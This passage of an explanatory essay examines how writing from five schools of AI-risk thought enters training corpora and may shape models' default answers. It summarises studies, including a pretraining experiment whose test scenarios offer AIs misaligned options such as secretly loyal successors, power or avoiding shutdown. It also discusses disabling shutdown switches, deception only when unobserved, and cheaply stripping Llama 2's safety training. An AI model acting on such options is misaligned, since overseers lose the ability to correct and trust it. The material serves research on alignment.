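These percentages compare sizes, and would be actual shares only if the corpus contained every document exactly once. Tice and colleagues checked their blocklist using LessWrong articles from a separate public dataset, so the check does not measure how much of the forum was in the corpus.

The 2022 collection is also an imperfect measure of alignment writing. It leaves out anything written since, along with most ethics and sceptical writing, which lowers the figure, but it also counts unrelated text, which raises it.

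It is also uncertain how much of the flagged text is about AI. Tice and colleagues designed the list to catch all 230 sample documents about misaligned AI or other hostile non-human minds while removing less than 10% of the data, so the 9.30% figure partly reflects a limit they set. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and the list catches science fiction and many articles on software, biology and military affairs. "Transformer" is one of its terms, so it might remove a guide to electrical substations. If only a tenth of the flagged text were about AI, the 2022 collection would equal about 2% of that tenth, compared with 0.2% of all the flagged text.

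Even then, specialist alignment writing would be a small fraction of the text about AI in models' training data. Most of the rest would come from people outside the five schools, such as journalists, programmers, marketers and novelists. Their writing may shape a model's general picture of AI more than any alignment researcher's does.

A school with a small share of the overall training data could still influence a model's answers to narrower questions. For those, the school's conditional share, its share of the text that resembles the question, may matter. Millions of news stories and film reviews resemble a question about whether AI is dangerous. Far fewer resemble a question about corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to accept correction), and specialists probably wrote most of the text on that topic.

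## How do the schools differ in style, vocabulary and cruxes?

A school's conditional share depends on its vocabulary as well as on how much it writes. A question about corrigibility resembles specialist alignment writing, while one about "recourse" (a person's means of challenging a decision) resembles academic ethics. Researchers have measured the vocabulary of safety and ethics papers, and the framing of risk on LessWrong. The evidence for agent foundations and sceptical writing is mostly individual texts.

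### Safety papers and ethics papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics set is the complete proceedings of AIES (833 papers) and FAccT (942 papers) since 2018. Safety has no such conference, so they began with the papers from their earlier review and added work, including preprints, by individual researchers and 35 organisations, ranging from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Google Research and Meta. Both sets consist of formal papers, so they largely miss the debate on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

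To find distinctive words in the titles and abstracts, they gave each word a score, which they call a log-likelihood ratio but label as a log-odds ratio in their plot. If "fairness" made up 9 of every 1,000 words in the ethics papers and 1 of every 1,000 in the safety papers, the odds ratio would be about nine, and the word's score would be the natural logarithm of that, about 2.2. A word equally common in both sets scores zero, and a word more common in the safety papers has a negative score.

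Words about racial disparity, injustice, recourse and facial recognition appear almost only in the ethics papers. Words about catastrophic risk, technical bugs, backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and inputs unlike the training data appear almost only in the safety papers. The ethics papers discuss methods for involving affected people in design and for treating people fairly when they belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. The safety papers instead discuss methods for tracing the computations inside a model and monitoring its written reasoning. They also discuss what the world might look like after artificial general intelligence arrives.

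Part of this contrast may come from how the researchers built the sets. Two conferences on one theme tend to have a more uniform vocabulary than a list that includes general research laboratories.

One of the two researchers also read the titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three labels for the risks it addresses. The most common ethics label was bias in automated decisions, used 843 times, and the most common safety label was suboptimal modelling choices, used 282 times. Some well-known terms from alignment debates were rare. Mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that pursues a goal of its own, came up 14 times, and wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own reward signal, came up 6 times. The labels record subjects, not wording, and nobody checked them independently. Still, a reader who knew AI safety only from these papers would probably think of it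 as a branch of engineering.

The fields also share subjects but often approach them differently. Both study how to explain what a model does, but ethics researchers usually want an explanation that a rejected loan applicant can understand and act on, while safety researchers want to understand, monitor and control the model. Both also study open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Ethics researchers write about who is liable for the harm these models cause, and safety researchers write about how criminals might misuse them. A count of shared words would therefore make the fields look more alike than they are.

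The vocabularies of AI safety and AI ethics seem to be converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared numerical representations of the documents' meaning year by year and found that the average similarity rose, mainly because safety papers moved towards the average ethics paper. They warn that AI writing tools may have contributed by making scientific prose more uniform.

### How often the two fields engage with each other

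Two fields can cover similar subjects with little discussion between them. To measure that discussion, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on two qualities, based on its title, abstract and full text. "Engagement" is how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. "Integration" is how far it combines both fields' concerns within one framework. They counted scores below 3 as low and the rest as high, which gave four categories.

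| Category | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Disengaged papers make up 95.4% of the 3,536 with a full text, but many of them mention the other field. Disengaged papers that refer to safety research make up 21% of all ethics papers, and those that refer to ethics research make up 34% of all safety papers. The model's instructions were also strict, and an ethics paper about a safety technique scored 1 for engagement unless it addressed safety research as a field. The 95.4% figure therefore measures a lack of substantive debate and should not be read as mutual ignorance.

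The researchers checked 272 of the model's decisions, covering all 172 papers it had first placed outside disengagement and only 100 it had placed in disengagement. Their agreement with the model was modest at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Where scores differed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own score if the reasons persuaded them. Kappa then rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures are not an independent test. The model may also have missed some debate in the disengaged papers that weren't checked, though it would have to have missed a great deal to change the overall picture.

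Few papers in either field reject the other's framing outright, but ethics papers do so more than four times as often as safety papers (1.48% compared with 0.34%). Some ethics papers argue that worries about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Safety papers more often mention ethical concerns alongside their own without discussing ethics researchers' positions.

When papers do engage, they often discuss human values. Methods for learning rewards from people feature in 25.42% of bridging papers and 37.50% of confrontational ones, but 10.14% of disengaged papers. A bridging paper might use such a method to study whose values a system should follow, while a confrontational one might express doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target. No bridging or confrontational paper deals with making models robust against attacks, but about a fifth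 of disengaged papers do.

The fields also disagree about evidence. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Most agreed that studies of people are valuable, but technical researchers tended to value them less and to collaborate less across disciplines. Bo and colleagues point out that training on human feedback treats a person as a source of training signals, not as someone to study. Several of the technical interviewees still criticised their own field's habit of reducing harm to a single score, though the interviewees had volunteered and were probably more interested in studies of people than most of their colleagues.

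### The forum style, before and after ChatGPT

LessWrong's norms instead favour careful argument, charitable readings of opponents and explicit probabilities. Moderators review each newcomer's first contribution. Readers vote on posts and comments, and votes from established users count for more. Some posts run to more than 20 pages, and the comments often examine the argument in similar detail.

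Some users of neighbouring sites also care about precision. One forum user said he could not answer a poll on AI alignment because his responses might range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. He wanted questions clear enough for a forecasting site.

Thought experiments are another feature of the style. One LessWrong post describes choosing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, knowing only that it would achieve some superhuman feat of technology. According to the post, carrying out such a plan would very probably kill everyone because of how much the plan has to change in the world, so the argument does not depend on malice or self-awareness. The post does not explain phrases such as "weighted by length", which suggests that its author expected readers to know them.

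A team of researchers measured how common this kind of writing is on LessWrong. They collected 901 posts with the tags "ai-risk" and "alignment", along with 12,768 comments, from 30 November 2021 to 30 November 2023, a year on each side of ChatGPT's release. They first read 20 posts and comments, then studied six posts closely, and identified two framings. "Abstract" risk comes from an advanced AI's own actions, as in the argument about random plans. "Tangible" risk comes mostly from people who misuse existing systems, for example to write malware or build weapons. In one tangible post, the writers report that they removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 using one graphics processor and less than $200.

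The team then classified 884 posts automatically. They wrote 32 example sentences for each framing, such as one about nanobots that turn all matter on Earth into paperclips and one about tricking ChatGPT into producing harmful content. A program measured how similar each post was to each sentence. A post's score for a framing was a weighted average of its similarity to the closest sentence (70%) and its average similarity to all 32 (30%). Each post was labeled with the framing for which it scored higher.

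Three people also classified 40 of the posts and then discussed them until they agreed. The program matched their final decision on 34 of the 40 (85%). Before the discussion, any two of the people had agreed on about 80% of the posts. Because the sample is small, the program's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. Many posts contained both framings, and the program's mistakes were most common where its two scores were low.

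The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT's release to 39.5% afterwards. A stricter analysis of only the 55% of posts with the clearest scores found a shift of 0.41 standard deviations. A smaller shift of 0.29 followed GPT-4's release in March 2023, but it was no longer statistically significant under an even stricter cut-off. Posts from after GPT-4's release also came after ChatGPT's, so the two results overlap. A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that either release caused the change.

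The researchers conclude that the forum's authors shared one conversation and had not split into two camps, because 94% of them wrote posts of both kinds. That figure is hard to reconcile with the researchers' other data. Writing both kinds takes at least two posts, and 454 authors wrote the 901 posts, so nearly all of them would have had to write about two posts each. The researchers may have calculated the percentage from only some of the authors.

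LessWrong's posts do not represent a single view, which matters when estimating what a model learns from them. About six in ten posts still had the abstract framing after ChatGPT's release, but a large minority resembled prosaic safety. The balance in a training corpus would depend partly on which years' posts it includes.

### Agent foundations

Writers on agent foundations typically reduce a problem to an agent, its options and its goal, then show that some plausible way of reasoning fails. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent takes $5 when it could have had $10. Another example comes from work on corrigibility, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh illustrate with a 2015 workshop paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong.

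The basic problem of corrigibility would arise for any machine that cares only about earning points, whatever its internal design. Suppose a machine earns 10 points for finishing its task and none if someone switches it off first. It has a reason to disable the switch. If its designers award 20 points for a shutdown instead, it has a reason to press the switch itself. If they make both outcomes worth exactly 10 points, it has no reason to interfere with the switch or to keep it in working order.

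The agent foundations school accepts proofs and counterexamples as evidence, and an experiment on a current model would rarely settle its questions. It often defines its terms exactly. Which work belongs to the school is less clear, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use "agent foundations" for work on the mathematical properties of agentic systems (systems that act in pursuit of goals), and their examples include a paper on how disagreement about norms can hinder cooperation.

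### Sceptical writing and its rebuttals

Sceptics often write for general readers, and they tend to dispute the premises of the alignment debate before its conclusions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform society, because people invent methods, build applications and adopt them at different speeds. They consider "superintelligent" AI, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea. They expect people and organisations to remain in control, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They discuss misalignment alongside accidents, arms races and misuse, but believe that a normal technology calls for different remedies. The essay's influence led them to rename their newsletter from AI Snake Oil to AI as Normal Technology and to begin expanding the argument into a book.

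Critics of a survey of AI researchers showed the same habit of challenging the question. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the organisation AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Half of the 2,778 respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because many questions assumed the viewpoint of people who fear extinction. Some questions asked respondents to suppose that a machine able to outperform people at every task would eventually exist. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part but regretted it, because the survey named no mechanism by which extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at Hugging Face, objected that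 the survey had not recruited from the AI ethics conferences FAccT or AIES.

Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. She has a point, because respondents who dismiss the risk of extinction can say so in their answers. But Dietterich also objected that most respondents had not carefully analysed the risk, and a larger sample would not solve that problem.

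Other writers reject the older arguments for catastrophe but still take the risk seriously. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) examines two premises, orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Orthogonality is the claim that intelligence and good goals are independent. Instrumental convergence is the claim that many goals would lead an AI to seek the same things, such as resources, power and its own survival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined them in a story about an AI that must make exactly one million paperclips. Because it can never be certain of its count, it turns the solar system into equipment for checking.

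The essay responds that language models acquire their abilities mainly by imitating people, so their goals should be roughly human too. It makes an exception for reasoning models, which developers now train to reach correct answers in fields such as mathematics. That training rewards success rather than resemblance to people, so the models' goals might drift. Even models with humanlike goals might come into conflict with humanity over scarce resources, as people do with one another.

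To make this argument, the AI Frontiers essay has to explain the ideas it disputes. It uses "instrumental convergence" eight times and "orthogonality" seven times, and it retells the paperclip story. Sceptical writing can therefore make its opponents' terms more common in a training corpus, and a search for those terms would count this essay as text in the vocabulary of the people it criticises.

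People who warn about AI also repeat the sceptics' phrases. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". Its title, like that of the LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology*, plays on the phrase it rejects. But sceptics can hardly avoid naming the danger they dismiss, whereas people who write about the danger only need to repeat a sceptic's phrase if they think it is worth answering.

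A term's frequency is therefore poor evidence of how many writers accept the idea behind it. A model trained on a rebuttal could learn the objections along with the term. It could also learn to treat instrumental convergence as the natural point to argue about, which would favour one school's default crux even if the model sided with the critics.

### One question, five answers

The schools' differences are easier to see when they answer the same question, "Is a model safe once it has been trained on human feedback?" In this training, people compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then train the original model to give answers that the reward model rates higher. Each school's answer below is a reconstruction of its best case, and individual writers would differ on the details.

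A researcher in prosaic safety would want to measure how much safer the model has become. Feedback can make a model more helpful and more likely to refuse dangerous requests. But the reward model only approximates what people want, so a model can earn high ratings by flattering them or giving wrong answers that look right. The $200 experiment on Llama 2 suggests that safety training can also be easy to remove. The school's strongest argument is that researchers can use real systems to reproduce these failures, test remedies and compare the results. The crux is whether good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour in use, even when a model can recognise a test.

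People in agent foundations argue that developers can see how a system behaves in training and still be uncertain about its goals. Two systems could give identical answers to every training question, even if one aims to help people and the other aims for high ratings and helps only while someone is rating it. Both would get the same feedback, so developers could not use it to tell which system they had. Further tests would rule out some possibilities, but they could not reproduce a situation in which the system really is powerful enough to escape oversight. A theory of what training produces might fill that gap. This argument depends on whether trained models come to resemble goal-directed agents closely enough for the theory to apply.

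A typical forum discussion would soon turn to much more capable systems, and someone would probably estimate the chance of disaster. People can rate a summary because they can read the original article, but they may be unable to rate a plan that no human expert understands. If feedback training goes slightly wrong in a chatbot, users get bad answers and the developer corrects it, but there may be no second attempt if the same thing happens in a system that can take control. Success with today's models would then be weak evidence about the case that matters most. The crux is whether current methods will keep working as systems become more capable, or at least fail early enough for people to notice.

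Ethics researchers would ask whose feedback the developer used, and for whom the model is safe. Suppose 100 people rate a joke about a minority, and the 20 who belong to that minority find it degrading while the other 80 consider it harmless. If the developer keeps only the majority's verdict, the model learns that the joke is acceptable. Adding more raters from the same population would produce the same result with greater confidence. Attempts to make a model safe can also cause new harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a finding that methods for reducing toxic language have biased models' predictions against marginalised groups. The strength of this answer is that researchers can already identify and interview the people it concerns. Its crux is whether those people have real power to influence or challenge the system.

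A sceptic might reply that safety depends on how an organisation uses a model. A bank does not need perfectly honest cashiers, because it limits what each can do, checks the accounts and can reverse many transactions. An organisation could likewise restrict an AI system's permissions and review its actions, so an imperfectly trained model might be safe enough for one task and unsuitable for another. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also emphasises control by people and organisations. The crux is whether such control can work without alignment. AI Futures Project denies that it is enough, and the bank comparison would fail if the system could outwit everyone who checked it.

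| School | Framing of the question | Key terms | Accepted evidence | Crux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosaic safety | How does the training fail, and can developers fix it? | Reward hacking, sycophancy, robustness, jailbreak | Experiments and benchmarks on real models | Do test results predict behaviour in use? |
| Agent foundations | What goals does the training produce? | Corrigibility, embedded agency, decision theory | Proofs, counterexamples, simplified cases | Do trained models resemble idealised agents? |
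| Rationalist forum writing | Will the method still work on a superintelligence? | Orthogonality, instrumental convergence, paperclip maximiser | Detailed arguments, thought experiments, forecasts, some experiments | Will methods that work now keep working, or fail with enough warning? |
| Academic AI ethics | Whose feedback is it, and who bears the harm? | Fairness, accountability, recourse, participation | Audits, interviews, documented harms, fairness measurements | Can affected people influence and contest the system? |
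| Sceptical writing | Do people keep control of how the system works in practice? | Normal technology, hype, adoption, human control | The record of deployed systems, history, specific mechanisms | Is control enough without alignment? |

The answers are partly compatible, since a model could have poor test results, uncertain goals and unrepresentative raters at once. An assistant that mentioned only one of these problems might be accurate and still give a user a narrow view of the subject.

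### What might make a school's language easier to learn

Some writing styles might influence a language model more than their volume would suggest. What follows is conjecture, because no known study has compared how readily models learn the language of these five schools.

Coined phrases could give a school an advantage, because a model could form a strong association from relatively few examples. Most texts that use "instrumental convergence", for instance, discuss the same idea. Academic ethics relies more on everyday words such as "fair" and "transparent", and their many other uses, from sports reporting to descriptions of glass, could weaken the association with ethics. But everyday words also appear in many more users' questions, and academic ethics has distinctive phrases of its own, such as "algorithmic bias".

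Repeated examples might have a similar effect. The paperclip story appears in introductions, jokes and rebuttals, in slightly different words each time, so removing duplicates from a corpus would leave most versions in. A model would then be trained on the same idea in many contexts. Academic ethics also has widely cited cases, but an interview study usually presents its participants' particular experiences, which other writers are less likely to retell.

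Forum posts and agent foundations papers also tend to state premises and derive a conclusion step by step. A language model learns to predict what comes next, so it might easily reproduce an argument whose steps regularly appear in the same order. An ethnographic account of a welfare office may be just as well reasoned, but its conclusion depends on details that do not recur elsewhere.

An experiment could separate these effects from the effect of quantity. Researchers could choose terms from different schools that occur equally often in an open corpus, then have a base model complete passages in which each term belongs. If the model did better with coined terms than with everyday words given a specialised meaning, that would support the conjecture about vocabulary. Similar comparisons could test the effects of repeated examples and step-by-step arguments.

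## How can the mix of training text shape a model's default answers?

A base model continues a text the way similar texts in its training corpus continue, so its answer to a question about AI risk depends on what kind of writer usually discusses that question. A short formula shows how the amount each school writes and the words it uses could combine to produce a default answer. Nobody appears to have tested the formula on the five schools. The nearest evidence is a study of political opinions in training data and an experiment that changed what models' training text contained about AI.

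### Volume and wording

Imagine that the five schools wrote everything a model has seen about AI risk. P(A | B) stands for the probability of A given B. The chance that the model gives a particular answer is then a weighted average of the chances that each school would give it:

P(answer | question) = sum over schools of P(school | question) × P(answer | question, school)

The weight, P(school | question), is the school's conditional share. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, splits it into two parts:

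P(school | question) is proportional to P(question | school) × P(school)

Here P(school) is the school's share of all the text, and P(question | school) is how likely the school's writing is to contain a question worded like this one. Each school's weight is the product of these two numbers divided by the sum of these products across all schools. The weights therefore depend on both how much text each school has and how the question is worded.

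The example below uses invented numbers. The answer in question names loss of control as the main danger. The "fit" columns give only the ratios between the schools, because any common factor cancels out.

| School | Share of all text | Chance of naming loss of control | Fit: "aligning superintelligence" | Conditional share | Fit: "AI harms and accountability" | Conditional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
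| Prosaic safety | 35% | 0.6 | 2 | 27% | 1 | 14% |
| Agent foundations | 5% | 0.9 | 8 | 16% | 0 | 0% |
| Rationalist forum writing | 20% | 0.9 | 6 | 47% | 0.5 | 4% |
| Academic AI ethics | 30% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6% | 6 | 73% |
| Sceptical writing | 10% | 0.1 | 1 | 4% | 2 | 8% |

For the question about aligning superintelligence, multiplying each school's share of the text by its fit gives 70, 40, 120, 15 and 10, which total 255. Forum writing accounts for 120 of the 255, or 47% of the weight. Agent foundations has only 5% of the text but 16% of the weight. Multiplying each school's weight by its chance of naming loss of control and adding the results gives an overall chance of 74%.

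For the question about harms and accountability, the products are 35, 0, 10, 180 and 20, which add up to 245. Academic ethics now has 73% of the weight, and the chance of an answer that names loss of control falls to 20%, even though the corpus is the same. If the model's answers depended only on the overall shares and not on the wording, 47.5% of them would name loss of control for either question.

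Volume matters in this example, but less than the question does. If the forums had contained twice as much text and nothing else had changed, the 74% would rise to 79% and the 20% to 23%, whereas changing the question moved the result by 54 percentage points. Other invented numbers would make volume matter more, but it always affects answers through the conditional share. A school could therefore double its output on topics that users never ask about without changing the answers they get.

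### From a majority to unanimity

The formula gives probabilities, so what users see depends on how the program picks an answer. If it picks at random in proportion to those probabilities, about 74 of every 100 people who ask about aligning superintelligence will read that loss of control is the main danger. If it always picks the most likely answer, all 100 will.

Many systems use a setting between these extremes, called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The 74% then becomes 89%. (Real models choose one token at a time, so the effect on a whole answer is less tidy.)

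An answer can become the default even if its probability is below 50%. Suppose a model's probabilities for the crux it raises first are 40% for whether people will keep control, 35% for whether those affected have any recourse, and 25% for whether the technology will spread slowly. A program that always picks the most likely option will raise control every time, so all users would see the same default crux even though the writers in the corpus disagreed.

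### Where the formula is too simple

The formula assigns every text to one school, although an essay may explain one school's view to defend another's. It also leaves out writers who belong to no school. Their texts could form a sixth group, weighted heavily for broad questions about AI and lightly for technical questions about alignment.

Each school's share of the training text is also only a rough guide to how likely a model is to give that school's answer. A language model does not look up a school and copy its answer, and it may combine arguments that no single writer has combined. A tenth copy of an essay probably changes the model less than a new essay would.

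The formula's most serious simplification is that it leaves out who is answering. Users normally put their questions to an AI assistant, and a model playing that part may draw on text about how AI systems talk and behave as well as text about AI risk. The formula also describes a base model, and post-training can change the weights, the answers or both.

Even so, researchers can test the formula. If it holds, adding training text that closely resembles a question should change the model's answer much more than adding the same amount of unrelated text.

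### Political text and political stances

Politics is a useful comparison because researchers can sort political text into camps more easily than text about alignment. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia, Falcon2 and OLMo 3, three open models whose training corpora barely overlap. They analysed between about 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each training dataset, using two language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

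About 5.4% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus, by between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1. The two post-training datasets for OLMo 3 contained less political text, about 2.5% of documents, but it was more lopsided, at roughly 4.5 to 1 and 6.3 to 1. The true ratios may be higher, because the classifier missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones in a test on news articles labeled by humans.

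Ceron and colleagues next compared opinions on eight policy issues, including migration, social welfare and environmental protection. For each corpus, a third language model judged whether documents supported or opposed a policy. The corpus's score was the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their total. If 60 documents supported more social welfare and 40 opposed it, the score would be 0.2.

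The team scored the models on 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. Because small changes in wording can reverse a model's answer, they put each statement in six versions, including a negation, and combined each version with 12 sets of instructions. They collected 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 per statement.

The scores of models and corpora rose and fell together across the eight issues, with an average correlation of 0.88. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers move exactly in step, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The base version of OLMo 3 already had a correlation of 0.92 with its pretraining data and 0.91 with its midtraining data. After the first stage of post-training, the correlation with that stage's data was 0.96. Falcon2's correlation was 0.88. Pythia's was 0.66, which was not statistically significant, partly because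 the model gave many invalid answers.

The result fits the idea of a conditional share. Nearly 95% of the pretraining documents were neutral, but they did not make most of the models neutral on most issues. A recipe or a football report has little bearing on a question about migration, no matter how many the corpus contains.

But the study does not show that the corpora caused the models' opinions, and Ceron and colleagues describe their correlations as "associative rather than causal". The pretraining corpora have almost the same pattern of opinions, with an average correlation of 0.96, so Falcon2's answers would probably correlate almost as well with OLMo 3's training data as with its own. Convincing evidence would require corpora that differ in their opinions, and models trained on them that differ in the same way.

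Each correlation rests on only eight pairs of numbers, one for each issue. Language models also did the classifying, and any leanings they share with the models being studied could make the two sets of scores look more alike. A high correlation doesn't mean that a model copies the proportions in its data. If a corpus scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three issues and a model scored 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the correlation would be perfect even though the model's opinions were far stronger.

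### Changing what models read about AI

Tice and colleagues tested cause and effect by training models on different text. They compared four base models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small by current standards. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining, not counting any text they added.

The team trained the unfiltered model on ordinary web text. For the filtered model, they removed the documents their AI blocklist flagged and replaced them with others from the same corpus. They trained the remaining two models on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One set of synthetic documents shows AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other shows them behaving well in similar situations. The synthetic documents imitate research papers,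 news articles, lectures, textbook chapters and science fiction.

The test had 4,174 questions, each of which puts an AI in a difficult situation and offers two actions. In one example, the AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals, or make it appear faithful while it is secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The misaligned action always has some attraction, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The team asked each question in eight formats, with the two actions in both orders.

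Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcast transcripts, including posts by Anthropic and the safety organisation Redwood Research, essays by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and the scenario *AI 2027*. Tice and colleagues produced thousands of synthetic documents for each of these questions. Claude wrote the other 1,503 questions from a textbook, and the team held them out by making no documents to match them.

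The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. The post-training figures were measured without a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's question).

| Training text | Base model, article questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, article questions | After post-training, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
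| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misalignment text added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Alignment text added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Adding examples of good behaviour had by far the largest effect on the base models, and the effect carried over to the held-out questions, which had no matching documents. Adding examples of bad behaviour raised the rate by six points on the article questions and made no difference on the held-out ones. Perhaps the unfiltered corpus already contained so much text about dangerous AI that the model learned little from more of it.

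The comparison between the unfiltered and filtered models is the most relevant to ordinary training data, because neither model was trained on synthetic documents. It suggests that ordinary text about AI made the base model 14 points more likely to choose the misaligned action. But the blocklist removed science fiction and much other text along with alignment writing, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much alignment writing contributed, if at all.

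The test's design may account for some of the gap. Each question appears in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to choose by position, which would pull its score towards 50%. This could explain only a small part of the difference unless the tendency was extreme. If a model chose by position on a fifth of the questions and otherwise matched the filtered model, it would score about 35%, still well below 45%. Some of the difference could also be chance, because pretraining is so expensive that the team trained each model only once.

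### What changed after post-training

All four models then received the same post-training. The team first used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of requests and good responses. This stage used 2.15 million conversations, about 4 billion tokens over two passes. The team then used preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other.

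The model with added alignment text remained the least likely to choose the misaligned action, though its rate rose slightly, from 9% to 13%. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to a mismatch in subject between the post-training data, which dealt with toxic content and dangerous requests from users, and the synthetic documents, which dealt with deception and power-seeking by AI systems. When a system prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was 9% for this model and 34% for the unfiltered model.

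After post-training, the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models was four points, down from 14 in the base models. It varied with the system prompt, reaching ten points when the prompt said only that the model was an AI assistant. Ordinary text about AI therefore still had a detectable effect, but in most settings a much smaller one.

Most surprisingly, the rate for the model with added misalignment text fell from 51% to 27%, below the unfiltered model's 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that represents it more clearly, because post-training then has a definite target. They did not test this explanation, and another result complicates it. The model had already become less likely to choose the misaligned action early in midtraining, while it was still receiving documents about misbehaving AI.

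If the explanation is right, training on a lot of text about a view won't necessarily lead a finished assistant to adopt it. A model with detailed knowledge of one school's arguments might learn to set them aside more easily than a model trained on very little text about them.

### The effect of timing

Tice and colleagues also varied when they added the synthetic text. Some models received about 500 million tokens of it, only during midtraining. Others received it in a short final run of 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic. The figures below are for the article questions, again with no system prompt after post-training. The model with no added text scored 45% before post-training and 35% after.

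| When the text was added | Alignment text, base model | Alignment text, after post-training | Misalignment text, base model | Misalignment text, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9% | 13% | 51% | 27% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 67% | 45% |
| Short final run | 1% | 15% | 74% | 46% |

Text added late in training had a stronger effect on the base models than earlier text, even though there was only about a tenth as much of it. After post-training, adding alignment text only during midtraining gave about half the benefit of using the same kind of text throughout when the models were tested without a system prompt, and about four-fifths when they were given the system prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless.

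Misalignment text added late in training also still had an effect after post-training. Models that received it finished at 45% and 46%, compared with 35% for the model that received none. The unexpected improvement therefore occurred only when the misalignment text was present throughout.

Timing could also affect how much each school influences a model. If developers chose midtraining text that favoured one school, that school might influence the model more than its share of all the training text would suggest. Counting only the pretraining data would not show this.

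### What the experiment leaves open about the schools

The test measures what a model predicts an AI will do, not which danger it ranks as most important, whose arguments it rates as convincing, or what it would raise first in a discussion of AI risk. A model could choose the aligned action every time and still tell users that loss of control is the only danger worth their attention.

The documents about well-behaved AI might even strengthen that view. Many of them describe an AI that considers deceiving people or taking power and then decides against it. These show good conduct, but they also treat AI safety as a matter of whether the system will deceive or overpower people. Few readers would come away asking who can appeal against an unfair automated decision. The model that scored 9% might therefore be more likely than the unfiltered model to give loss of control as the central issue by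 default. Tice and colleagues released their models, so anyone could test this.

The questions come mainly from prosaic safety, forum-style essays and related writing. Even the held-out questions share a format and many subjects with the synthetic documents, so results on them show that the effect extends to new situations similar to those in the documents, but not that training text sets a model's opinions in general.

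Further results suggest the effect is fairly narrow. The added documents barely changed the base models' scores on a test of broad personality traits such as openness and agreeableness. The team also tried adding fiction during midtraining, including about 881 million tokens of classic stories, such as Huckleberry Finn's, rewritten to feature kind and steadfast AI companions. The stories worked much less well than the documents about specific high-stakes decisions, despite containing more tokens.

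One explanation, based on the formula, is that a tale about a river journey has little in common with a question about designing a successor. Tice and colleagues offer another, that most of a story's words describe plot, scenery and other characters. Either way, counting all text that portrays AI favourably would have been a poor guide to the models' answers.

The size of the change in training text also matters. In the main experiment, each set of synthetic documents was about 60 times the size of the alignment collection that Kirchner and colleagues assembled in 2022. Differences in the amount of text from each school would be smaller still, so their effect could be weaker. But a few specialist essays might be enough to influence a model's answers on a subject that hardly anyone else discusses.

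An experiment on how schools of alignment thought influence models would need to vary the schools' writing in the training data directly. Researchers could take identical corpora, add the same amount of text from a different school to each, train a model on each corpus, and ask the models open questions about AI risk. Tice and colleagues estimate that training one of their models from scratch cost about $35,000, so a well-funded academic group could afford such a study.

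### Can post-training overwrite what pretraining taught?

Most people use post-trained assistants, not base models. If post-training replaced every opinion a model learned in pretraining, each school's share of the pretraining corpus would hardly affect the answers they get.

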